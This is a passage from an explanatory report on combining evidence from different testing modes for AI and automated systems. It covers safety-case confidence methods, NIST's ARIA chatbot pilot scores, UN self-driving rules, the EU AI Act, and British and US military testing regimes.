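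The three claims may also share a team, a budget and research findings, so they may not be independent. When all the claims must be true, a common cause of failure has the opposite effect from the one it had on the shop's two tests, because it makes the claims more likely to be true or false together. Two claims that are each 90% certain have an 81% chance of both being true if they are independent, but a 90% chance if they are always true or false together. Assessors therefore need to know how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion before they can tell whether a shared assumption makes their calculated confidence too high or too low.

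Simple multiplication also penalises careful work, because every additional claim that is less than certain lowers the total. A developer who states an assumption therefore gets a worse score than one who leaves it unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand, which makes it depend even more on the assessors' judgement.

When two kinds of evidence support the same claim, some methods make the more dangerous mistake of multiplying the doubts about each. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, give an example in which tests and formal verification independently support the claim that a system is fit for use. If confidence is 0.75 in one and 0.5 in the other, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The same method gave misleading results for Littlewood and Wright's examples. If the weaker evidence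 could be right only when the stronger was also right, it would add nothing, and the combined confidence would stay at 0.75.

Herd and colleagues use a more detailed calculus called subjective logic, which separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, belief is r/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Eight favourable observations with no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8, and another eight from a separate source raise it to 0.89. But if the second eight are the same conversations scored differently, belief should stay at 0.8. The calculus has separate rules for combining dependent and independent evidence, but the assessor has to decide which applies. Herd and colleagues say that treating dependence systematically is an important next step.

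Critics object that these methods can produce implausible results, which is a more serious problem than difficult mathematics. Graydon and Holloway found this with all 12 proposals for calculating confidence that they examined, after changing the proposers' own examples. People who write safety cases seem to share these doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 of them, recruited through the researchers' professional contacts. Most relied on checklists, reviews by colleagues and searches for defeaters. They worried about the extra work that numerical methods require, the lack of guidance, and whether the results could be trusted.

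The extra work may be a smaller obstacle than they feared. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that assessing a safety case with about 350 parts would take 13 hours with Certus (their own method), 14 with a method that uses Bayesian networks, and 26 with one that uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. They assumed five minutes for each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision, and did not time anyone doing the work. They also assumed that software would supply sensible default settings, without which Certus would need more than 10,000 decisions. Still, 26 hours is little compared with the 100 person-years that, according to Bloomfield and Littlewood, engineers spent on safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of Paris railway software.

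Making the numbers trustworthy is harder. Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models for the probabilities, using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert opinion. Other people could repeat the exercise, which is difficult with human experts. But language models often learn from similar data and may make similar mistakes, so their agreement could also come from a shared assumption.

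The developers of Assurance 2.0 take a middle position. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses it on four criteria: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the argument withstands challenge, and what risks remain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) still presents a method for calculating confidence, using different formulas depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are.

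Their manifesto also suggests a way to use rough numbers even if no one believes the final figure. Assessors change one estimate at a time and see which change affects the result most. In the example of the two kinds of evidence, the shop would find that the 5% chance of an outdated returns policy matters most. Comparing the testers' copy with the current policy might take ten minutes and would be more useful than another 10,000 test conversations.

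## What should be concluded when the kinds of testing disagree?

Suppose the shop's assistant makes almost no mistakes in 2,000 scripted conversations, but in the trial one customer in ten says it was no help. Whether the shop should trust the laboratory results, trust the customers, or average the two depends on why the results differ. The scores from a NIST pilot that tested the same applications in three ways show how much work it can take to find the reason.

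### The ARIA pilot

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the NIST programme of the same name. All seven were chatbots that used language models, and each handled at least one of three scenarios that stood in for more serious risks.

In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a harmless substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that suited the user's diet, allergies and preferences, which represented the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, it had to give correct travel information, because language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods. An application broke a scenario's rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content,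 so a TV chatbot that refused to discuss anything would also fail.

Every application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, a script sent it fixed prompts. NIST (2025) lists all 16 prompts, of which three are for TV, eight for meals and five for travel. The meal prompts all concern one Fourth of July barbecue of hamburgers and hot dogs, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a $50 budget or a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break the rules. They came from a public contest, open to any adult living in the United States, in which 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

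In field testing, people used the applications without trying to break them. NIST told each tester to find out about a TV series, plan a meal and plan a trip, but testers chose the series, meal and destination themselves and stopped when they had what they needed. In *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) planned to recruit federal government volunteers and called the conditions "pseudo-real world". Because recruits followed set tasks and didn't have to cook the meal or take the trip, this was a laboratory evaluation with human users, not a real-world trial.

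### From 508 dialogues to one score

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues by answering fixed questions, such as whether the application had done what it claimed to do, broken a rule or given outdated information. Field testers also filled in a questionnaire, in which they rated the information on seven-point scales, for example from unhelpful to helpful, and said whether they had received spoilers, unsuitable food suggestions or false travel information. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

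NIST combined the answers in what it calls a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with three of the applications, using 196 sessions and the opinions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Every answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. The tree averages the answers to each question, then averages the questions, and then averages the annotators' score with the testers' score. It uses medians instead of means for the field testers' questionnaires, and model testing has no testers' score because a script conducted the conversations. Each of the three levels of testing gets one score, and the overall score is the highest of these.

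| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The worst result came from red teaming for the travel application, field testing for the TV application and model testing for the meal planner. A tester who ran only the five travel prompts would have judged that application almost free of risk, and one who only watched people plan meals would have missed the highest score in the table.

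NIST warns readers not to compare the applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. The lack of estimates also weakens comparisons between levels for a single application, though in that case the task is the same. NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind, the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, in September 2026.

### Five causes of disagreement

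Before looking for a cause, testers should check that the results actually conflict. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that red teamers often only want examples of bad behaviour and don't try to measure how common it is. An application can therefore do badly in red teaming and well in field testing without either result being wrong.

If two results conflict over the same claim, there are five possible explanations. A good check changes the factor behind one of them and keeps the other four factors fixed.

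| Cause | How it could arise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A different object | The developer changed the application between tests, or one test left out part of it | Compare version records, then rerun the earlier prompts on the later version |
| A different population | The users, or the things they ask for, differ | Put one group's requests through the other test |
| A different measure | The tests ask different questions about the output | Compare only the questions that both tests share |
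| A different scorer | Users judge one test and experts the other | Have the same people score both, without telling them which is which |
| Chance | One test has too few cases | Repeat it with new cases and calculate the standard error |

The TV application shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its field-testing score is its worst mainly because the field testers' questionnaires scored 5.00, the midpoint of the scale. The typical tester was neutral about whether the information was helpful or complete. But at least half of the testers strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which gives a risk score of 0 on that question.

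On the annotators' question about rule-breaking, the TV application scored 5.00 in model testing, 5.40 in red teaming and 3.26 in field testing, which is almost the opposite pattern from its overall scores. It followed the spoiler rule best at the level where its overall score was worst. A buyer concerned about spoilers should therefore draw a different conclusion from these tests than one concerned about viewer satisfaction.

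Even the type of average can change which level scores worst. If the tree took the mean of the field testers' five question scores, as it does for red teamers, their score would fall from 5.00 to 3.33. The field-testing level's score would then fall from 4.29 to 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would replace it as the worst level.

The score for low-value information also seems to depend more on the level of testing than on the application. It is 4.69 in red teaming for all three applications, and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. The annotators did not answer the question about low-value information for model testing, so it can raise only the red teaming and field testing scores.

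NIST designed the pilot so that it could separate the scorer's effect from other causes of disagreement. Annotators apply the same questions at every level, and NIST does not tell them which level a dialogue comes from, although they can often recognise an attack (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*). Comparing only the annotators' scores therefore removes most of the difference between scorers, but it can't reveal a mistake in the annotation scheme, which would affect all three levels.

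Users and annotators can disagree because they know different things. Someone who has never seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, whereas the annotators had reference material about the plot. The pilot plan therefore included measuring the gap between the spoilers people were exposed to and the ones they noticed.

Annotators also disagree among themselves. Asked whether an application had broken a rule, they first answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and gave no verdict another 334 times. After calibration, in which annotators review difficult cases and try to reach a consensus, the count was 49 yes and 218 no. The share of yes answers among the definite ones fell from 29% to 18%. The two counts may cover different dialogues, so stricter judgement may not explain the whole fall, but a change of that size could easily decide whether an application passes.

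### Why did the meal planner do so badly in model testing?

The meal planner has the widest gap, with 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask when they plan meals.

The published scores rule out the users as the main cause. Annotators also read the field conversations and gave them 3.56. If the users had overlooked the problems, the annotators' score should have been close to the 6.30 from model testing. The difference in questions doesn't explain the gap either. On the five questions that annotators answered at every level, the meal planner still averaged 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing.

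The remaining possible explanations are the requests, the application and chance. To test the requests, someone could send the field testers' messages by script. If the score drops to around 3, the barbecue prompts were unusually hard or odd. One of them, for example, asks for the meat to be as raw as possible. If the score stays around 6, the cause is either how the script conducts a conversation or a change in the application.

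NIST's rules required each application to start every session in the same state throughout the evaluation. Rerunning the eight original prompts after field testing would be a better check for changes than reading the version label that NIST's test interface returns. The developers wrote that label themselves, and NIST reached their models over the internet, so a model could have changed while its label stayed the same.

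Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Greenberg and colleagues caution that the high scores come from small samples. If the score were an average of eight independent yes-or-no answers, half of them bad, its standard error would be √(0.25/8), or about 1.8 points on the ten-point scale. The gap of 3.5 points is about twice that, even without allowing for uncertainty in the field-testing score. The eight prompts are also variations on one barbecue, so they provide less information than eight unrelated requests would. Greenberg and colleagues are considering ways to add uncertainty to the tree, including bootstrapping, which recalculates a score many times from random resamples of the data.

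### How the rule changes the verdict

A buyer usually has to accept or reject an application before knowing every cause of the disagreement. Suppose a buyer requires a risk score of no more than 4. This threshold is hypothetical, since NIST sets none and says that ARIA is not for certification, but it illustrates how much the buyer's decision depends on the rule for combining results.

| Rule | Travel | TV spoilers | Meal planning |
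|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | Pass (2.88) | Fail (4.29) | Fail (6.30) |
| Equal average | Pass (1.99) | Pass (3.38) | Fail (4.16) |
| Average with field testing counted twice | Pass (2.08) | Pass (3.61) | Pass (3.82) |
| Only field testing can fail it | Pass (2.36) | Fail (4.29) | Pass (2.80) |
| Only model testing can fail it | Pass (0.72) | Pass (2.29) | Fail (6.30) |
| Only red teaming can fail it | Pass (2.88) | Pass (3.55) | Pass (3.39) |

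The travel application passes under every rule. The verdicts on the other two depend on the buyer's choice.

One option is to take the **worst result** as the overall verdict. NIST's tree uses this rule at the top, and the design document rightly warns that a single average can let strengths in one area hide weaknesses in another. The drawback is that the verdict may come from the least reliable test, as when the meal planner fails because of eight prompts.

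The rule also becomes harsher as testers add tests. Suppose an application's true score is 3.5 at every level, and each measurement has a standard error of 1. Each level has a 31% chance of scoring above 4 by bad luck. The chance that at least one does is 67% with three levels and would be 97% with ten tests. A developer who knows this has a reason to test less. If testers averaged the three levels instead, the same application would wrongly fail only 19% of the time.

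Strengths can also hide weaknesses further down the tree, even when the worst result is taken at the top. The TV application's score of 5.40 for rule-breaking in red teaming is above the pass mark, but averaging it with milder scores brings the overall red-teaming score down to 3.55.

**A weighted average** makes sense when the tests are repeated measurements of the same quantity, because random errors partly cancel. When the tests measure different things, a good score on one can hide a real failure on another. The weights are also hard to justify, and a buyer who chooses them after seeing the scores can choose ones that give the verdict they want. The meal planner, for example, passes once field testing counts for about 1.4 times as much as each of the other levels.

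**Veto by one mode.** The last three rows of the table show that the value of a veto depends on which testing mode holds it. A veto works better when it is tied to a type of finding instead of a testing mode. For example, a single confirmed counterexample from a script, an attacker or a volunteer disproves the claim that the meal planner never suggests an ingredient the user is allergic to, no matter how many users are satisfied. But a red team's findings provide little evidence about whether people find the TV application helpful.

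Even if one kind of testing is enough to reject a system, it should not be enough to approve one. A buyer who relied only on red teaming would accept all three applications, including the one that scored 6.30 in other testing.

**Further testing** is the only one of the four rules that can reveal the cause of a disagreement, but it takes time, and somebody bears the risk in the meantime. The buyer could delay the meal planner, or release it for people without allergies and have it refuse requests from anyone else. The buyer also needs to write down beforehand which decision each result will lead to. Otherwise, the developer can keep testing until it gets a favourable score.

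For the meal planner, the next test could use 200 varied requests based on the field testers' conversations, sent by script and scored by the same annotators. The standard error on a yes-or-no question would then be at most 0.35 points instead of 1.8. A score well above 4 would mean that the good field-testing result was misleading, and the buyer should reject the application. If the score were near 3, the buyer could accept the application for ordinary meals, but the developer would still have to check the original eight transcripts to see what it told the guest with the nut allergy.

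## How do existing testing regimes combine them?

A regulator, unlike a buyer, has to write the rule for weighing test results before seeing any, and for products that nobody has built yet. The UN rules on automated driving that governments adopted in Geneva on 24 June 2026 are the most thorough attempt so far, and they draw on all four testing modes. Most other regimes for AI require fewer modes, and developers of general-purpose models still decide much of their testing for themselves.

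### The UN rules and when they apply

The rules cover systems that do all of the driving, at least under stated conditions. Systems that only assist a driver come under a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

Governments adopted the new rules in two votes, under two treaties. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties that lets a manufacturer with approval from one country sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The second version, a Global Technical Regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition.

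Neither version binds manufacturers yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still calls Regulation 185 a draft. It will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the expected entry into force as about a month after the vote, which does not fit this procedure.

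The Global Technical Regulation has no common starting date for manufacturers. Each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it, and a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026)). The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). China has drafted a compulsory national standard that covers the same subjects and adds uniform test scenarios, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

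The approach predates the rules. In 2021, a UN working party described a method that combined audits, simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring. In November 2024, the forum that later adopted the rules endorsed guidelines on safety requirements and test methods, according to *ADS*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

### What each part contributes

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi that will drive on city streets at up to 50 km/h. One danger is that a child steps out from behind a parked van. Each part of the rules requires different evidence about that danger.

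| Part of the rules | Testing mode | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concept | Theoretical analysis | Identifies the danger and how the taxi should respond, even with a broken sensor | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| Audited safety management system | Process review | Shows who can approve a software change and which tests they must repeat | Whether the taxi brakes in time |
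| Simulation | Laboratory evaluation | Tries thousands of combinations of speed, light and position | Whether the simulated sensors and brakes behave like real ones |
| Track tests | Laboratory evaluation | Measures how the real taxi responds to a dummy child | Most of the combinations, because each run takes time |
| Road tests | Real-world trial | Exposes the taxi to real streets, vans and pedestrians | Dangerous events, which seldom occur |
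| In-service monitoring | Real-world trial, continued after release | Collects crashes and near misses from the whole fleet | How to protect the first people exposed |

The safety management system covers the vehicle's whole life, including development, and internal and external auditors review it periodically. The audit is the only part of the rules that provides evidence before approval about software the company will install later.

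The manufacturer uses the safety case to connect the parts and show that the taxi's remaining risk is not unreasonable. Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". If the manufacturer claims that the taxi avoids children who step out from behind vans, a reader should be able to trace that claim to the simulation results, then to the track tests that support the simulator, and then to the records of who ran those tests.

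Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 on choosing tests. Manufacturers must consider normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action to avoid a crash, and system failures. They must also state the metrics and targets they use to decide whether their tests cover the vehicle's operating conditions, which the industry calls the operational design domain.

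The choice of metric can matter more than the target. Suppose the company describes each street scene by ten factors, such as weather, the height of the sun and the colour of the van, and gives each factor five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A common shortcut is to test every pair of values at least once, which takes about 50 well-chosen tests. The company could then report 100% coverage of pairs after trying 0.0005% of the combinations. If the taxi fails to detect a child only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the van is white, those 50 tests may well not reveal it.

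Assessors must also check that the "combined coverage" of simulation, track tests and road tests is enough to support the safety case. The company can therefore use simulation to fill a gap in its track tests. Road tests are one of the three required kinds of test, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it interprets the regulation as meaning that miles driven are not evidence. But a mileage total doesn't show how often a particular hazard came up, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

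The manufacturer carries out most of the tests, and the authority checks them, partly by running confirmatory tests. Under a proposed guidance text, assessors would choose these tests based on the system description and the claims in the safety case, and could include situations at or beyond the edge of the operating conditions (GlobalAutoRegs). The engineering body SAE proposed adding that confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests, except for road tests, which nobody can repeat exactly (GlobalAutoRegs).

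Repeating a small number of tests is only a weak check. If 2% of the company's reported results are wrong and the authority repeats 20 tests chosen at random, it has a 33% chance of finding at least one wrong result (1 − 0.98²⁰). Assessors therefore also need the company's records and a reason to examine some results more closely than others.

In-service monitoring covers deaths and serious injuries, which are too rare to measure before release. Manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and revise their list of hazards based on what they learn. Vehicles must carry a recorder, and amendments of June 2026 require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). An investigator could use these images to see whether the child was visible before the taxi braked.

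### Checking simulation against physical tests

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead: false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when simulated conditions are easier than real ones and hide failures, which can kill people. False alarms are simulated failures that would not happen on a road, and they waste engineers' time.

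Braking provides a simple example. A vehicle travelling at speed v that begins to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. Suppose the simulated taxi brakes after 0.2 seconds at 8 m/s², while the real one, on the track, takes 0.3 seconds and manages only 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second, the simulator gives a stopping distance of 14.8 metres and the track gives 17.9. If the child is 17 metres away, the simulated taxi stops with two metres to spare and the real one hits her.

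The company could correct the simulator, or it could accept a simulated pass only if the taxi stops at least 3.1 metres short. That margin would be valid only near the speed at which the company measured it. At 100 km/h, the same two errors add up to 9.7 metres. A simulator checked in the city therefore needs another check before anyone relies on it for a motorway.

This is why the June amendments require manufacturers to state the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also required manufacturers to record assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical estimates of error, and to explain any difference between simulated and real results. The draft set no required level of accuracy. Quality has to be in proportion to the risk, so a rough simulation may be good enough for planning routes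 but not for deciding whether the taxi can stop for a child.

London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, so he has an interest in presenting simulation as compulsory. But the documentation he describes would also help a sceptical assessor, who can look up the conditions under which the company compared its simulator with a real vehicle and ask for a track test under different ones.

The earlier UN guidelines divided a simulator's credibility into five properties: what it can represent, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much skill it takes to use, and whether it suits the operating conditions in question. A simulator could reproduce dry-road braking to within a few centimetres and still be unsuitable for testing a taxi that has to work in snow.

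High overall agreement between simulated and physical tests can hide the errors that matter. Suppose the company runs 40 scenarios both ways. The taxi passes both versions of 30, fails both versions of three, fails five only in simulation, and fails two only on the track. The two methods agree in 33 of 40 cases, or 83%, but the simulator misses two of the five failures found on the track. An assessor should ask what share of real failures the simulator misses, and for that share to be based on far more than five failures.

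When results differ, engineers can look for the cause by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. They can connect the taxi's real computer to simulated sensors (hardware-in-the-loop testing), or drive the real taxi on an empty track while a computer adds a virtual child to the taxi's sensor data (vehicle-in-the-loop testing). If the taxi brakes late for the virtual child on the track but on time in the full simulation, the cause is probably the real vehicle or its computer. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six parts that may be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, the brakes and steering, and the computer with its driving software.

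Testers can use recordings of real roads to check whether the taxi's software notices the child, but not whether it avoids her, because the recorded sensor data does not change with what the taxi does. If the software brakes, the recorded street keeps approaching at the old speed. To test avoidance, they need a simulation or a real vehicle that responds to the brakes.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of driving simulation. Although 94% reported some form of validation or measurement, only 61 used more than one type of measure. The types include the realism of sensor data, the behaviour of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle and the safety of the outcome. Researchers can show that simulated images look more like photographs without showing that a car brakes at the same moment in simulation and in reality. Some studies in the review found that different simulators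 gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. An industry group is working on standard measures of simulation quality, but for now each assessor has to judge a manufacturer's choice of measures.

Simulation also can't contain what nobody has programmed into it. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation is useful for showing that a system copes with known triggers of failure but less suitable for arguing that it copes with unknown ones, and some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

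### Why there are few fixed pass marks

Conventional car safety rules often specify a test and the required result. The UN rules instead set general requirements, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*).

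The report of that meeting gives no reason for this approach. Earlier EU rules on fully automated vehicles take a similar approach because, according to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that tests must be supplemented with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

There are other good reasons not to prescribe fixed tests and thresholds. A city taxi and a motorway lorry face different dangers, so a single list of manoeuvres would miss much of what each one does. Manufacturers can also prepare for a test they know in advance. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. No approval test can measure the death rate, which is the figure people would most like to regulate. London suggests that the drafters avoided an accuracy threshold for simulation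 because accuracy depends so much on how engineers set up each toolchain.

The rules count a system as safe enough only if it drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to apply this standard, for example by modelling a reference driver or by describing good driving behaviour, and does not favour any approach (GlobalAutoRegs).

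That choice can determine whether a taxi meets the standard. Suppose the company's model driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7.5 m/s². At 50 km/h, the model driver stops within 23.3 metres and so avoids a child who steps out 25 metres ahead. A taxi that hits the child falls short of the standard. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the model driver needs 33.7 metres and would hit the child too, so the same taxi could be said to match the model driver. A fixed pass mark would set the same reaction time for every company. Under the proposed guidance, the company has to justify its choice, and an assessor has to know enough to challenge it.

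Two competent authorities may therefore reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient verdict counts in every participating country. Switzerland asked in January whether countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere must also meet the requirements on authorities' competence. The British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval must meet them. A manufacturer could look for the least demanding authority, as some AI developers might look for a lenient auditor. Detailed guidance could reduce differences between verdicts, and negotiators were still revising it in 2026.

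Safety cases are also hard to fit into American law, because they require an assessor's judgement, while federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, nevertheless supports the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements.

Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP that the rules are "not a compromise on safety". Nobody can check this against results yet, because authorities can't approve vehicles under Regulation 185 until it takes effect. Once they begin approving vehicles, useful evidence would include how often their confirmatory tests contradict manufacturers' results and whether approved vehicles crash less often than their safety cases predicted.

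### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to a much wider range of products but requires less testing in real use. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. These rules probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund assistant. Vehicles mostly remain under their own approval laws.

A provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, a risk analysis, and technical documentation that includes its test results. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand to suit the system's purpose. As with the UN rules, the law doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. For most of the listed uses, the provider then assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. After release, it must monitor performance and report serious incidents.

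Testing in real-world conditions is optional. Before testing an unreleased hiring tool on real applicants, a provider must submit a plan to the national authority, obtain the applicants' informed consent and be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. The trial can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. These conditions protect the applicants but limit the evidence. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, and if 5,000 take part without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 1,700 by the rule of three.

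Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need were late. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This law has entered into force, according to a headline beside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Until the rules apply, there will be no record of whether the Act's combination of documents and self-assessment keeps bad systems off the market.

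### Two British schemes

Two British regulators have started smaller schemes, which companies join voluntarily. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, runs the AI Airlock, where it works out with companies what evidence they should have to provide for a new kind of medical AI. The first round included a Philips tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports and a system from AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions using medical guidelines. Participants studied problems such as how to detect invented text and how to monitor a product once hospitals are using it. The MHRA chose seven more technologies for a second round.

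The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers AI Live Testing to firms that are ready to use an AI system with customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first participants. Each firm discusses its tests, safeguards and monitoring with the FCA and a technical partner while it introduces the system, and remains responsible for the outcome.

The Airlock comes before approval and mostly concerns which tests to run, whereas the FCA's scheme resembles a supervised pilot. Neither certifies a product. Both can reveal practical problems that a regulator would not find by reading documents, but the participants are few, and as volunteers they are probably more careful than average. If they have fewer incidents than other firms, that will not show that the scheme was the cause.

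### American military testing

The US military separates two questions that other regimes often mix. In developmental testing, engineers and contractors check whether a system meets its specification, mostly under controlled conditions, and fix the problems they find. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy, and testers assess whether the unit can do its job with the system. A drone that identifies 95% of vehicles in a developmental test can fail an operational test because its operator has no time to look at the screen.

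Operational testing falls between a laboratory evaluation and a real-world trial, since the soldiers are real users but the battle is staged. Its main strength is independence. For major weapons programmes, the contractor's employees may take part in the operational test only in roles they would also have in combat, and full production cannot begin until an office outside the programme has reported to Congress. The two stages therefore control whether a programme can move to full production, while the British schemes have no such control.

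That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has had less capacity since May 2025, when the defence secretary ordered it cut to 46 staff. Richard and colleagues found that AI agents also make the method harder to apply. For example, an agent with persistent memory may have changed by the time the report reaches Congress.

### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models rely mainly on laboratory evaluation before release. They run benchmarks and red teams, test for dangerous skills, publish some of the results and then monitor use. No one can list the operating conditions of such a model the way a taxi company can list its streets and speeds, so full test coverage is hard to define.

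The EU is the main exception to the voluntary approach. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable models to test them, including with adversarial testing, and also to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Providers can do much of this work themselves. In the United States, leading companies pledged in the September accord to hire outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force.

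Australia has a proposed law on independent evaluations. A legal duty could prevent a developer from refusing to be examined. Its value would still depend on who chooses the evaluators, what they can see and whether they can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI and its assessors had to settle these points by contract.

The usual practice for these models includes no agreed way to check laboratory results against real-world performance, so a developer can publish a benchmark score without measuring how well it predicts anything that happens after release. Under the UN driving rules, by contrast, a taxi company has to explain every difference between its simulator and the track.

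| Regime | Testing modes required | Who performs the tests | Evidence that the regime works |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | All four, with monitoring after release | The manufacturer; authorities audit it and can run confirmatory tests | None yet, because Regulation 185 has not taken effect |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Theoretical analysis, process review and laboratory evaluation; trials before release are optional | Mostly the provider, which often also assesses its own compliance | None yet, because the main duties do not apply until 2027 and 2028 |
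| AI Airlock | None; the company and the regulator choose | The company, with the MHRA | Lessons from a small number of products, without a comparison group |
| FCA AI Live Testing | None; in practice a supervised real-world trial | The firm, with support from the FCA and a technical partner | Too few firms and too little time to judge |
| US military testing | Laboratory evaluation, then staged use by real soldiers | Contractors and the programme first, independent testers afterwards | Decades of use on conventional weapons; Richard and colleagues found its assumptions weaker for AI agents |
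| General-purpose models | In the EU, documentation and laboratory evaluation for the most capable; elsewhere mostly voluntary | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Some companies have added safeguards after tests; nobody has measured how much harm this prevented |

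## How would a layered testing regime be written down?

Governments write testing regimes for whole industries, but a single organisation can also write one for a single system. Suppose a clinic receives 400 messages a day through its website, of which about 5%, or 20, are urgent. Nurses answer all messages in order of arrival. The clinic wants an assistant built on a language model to read each message and the patient's record, then sort the message as urgent or routine. Nurses would read urgent messages the same day and routine ones within three days.

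TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a tool that already does this task. It has sorted messages for a medical group in Southern California since March 2023. Across more than three million messages, it was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for patients' own ratings of urgency.

### Stating the claim

The clinic's main claim is that the assistant ranks fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent messages as routine, and the clinic requires 95% confidence in it. The claim covers the version installed on 1 February and adult patients who write in English through the website.

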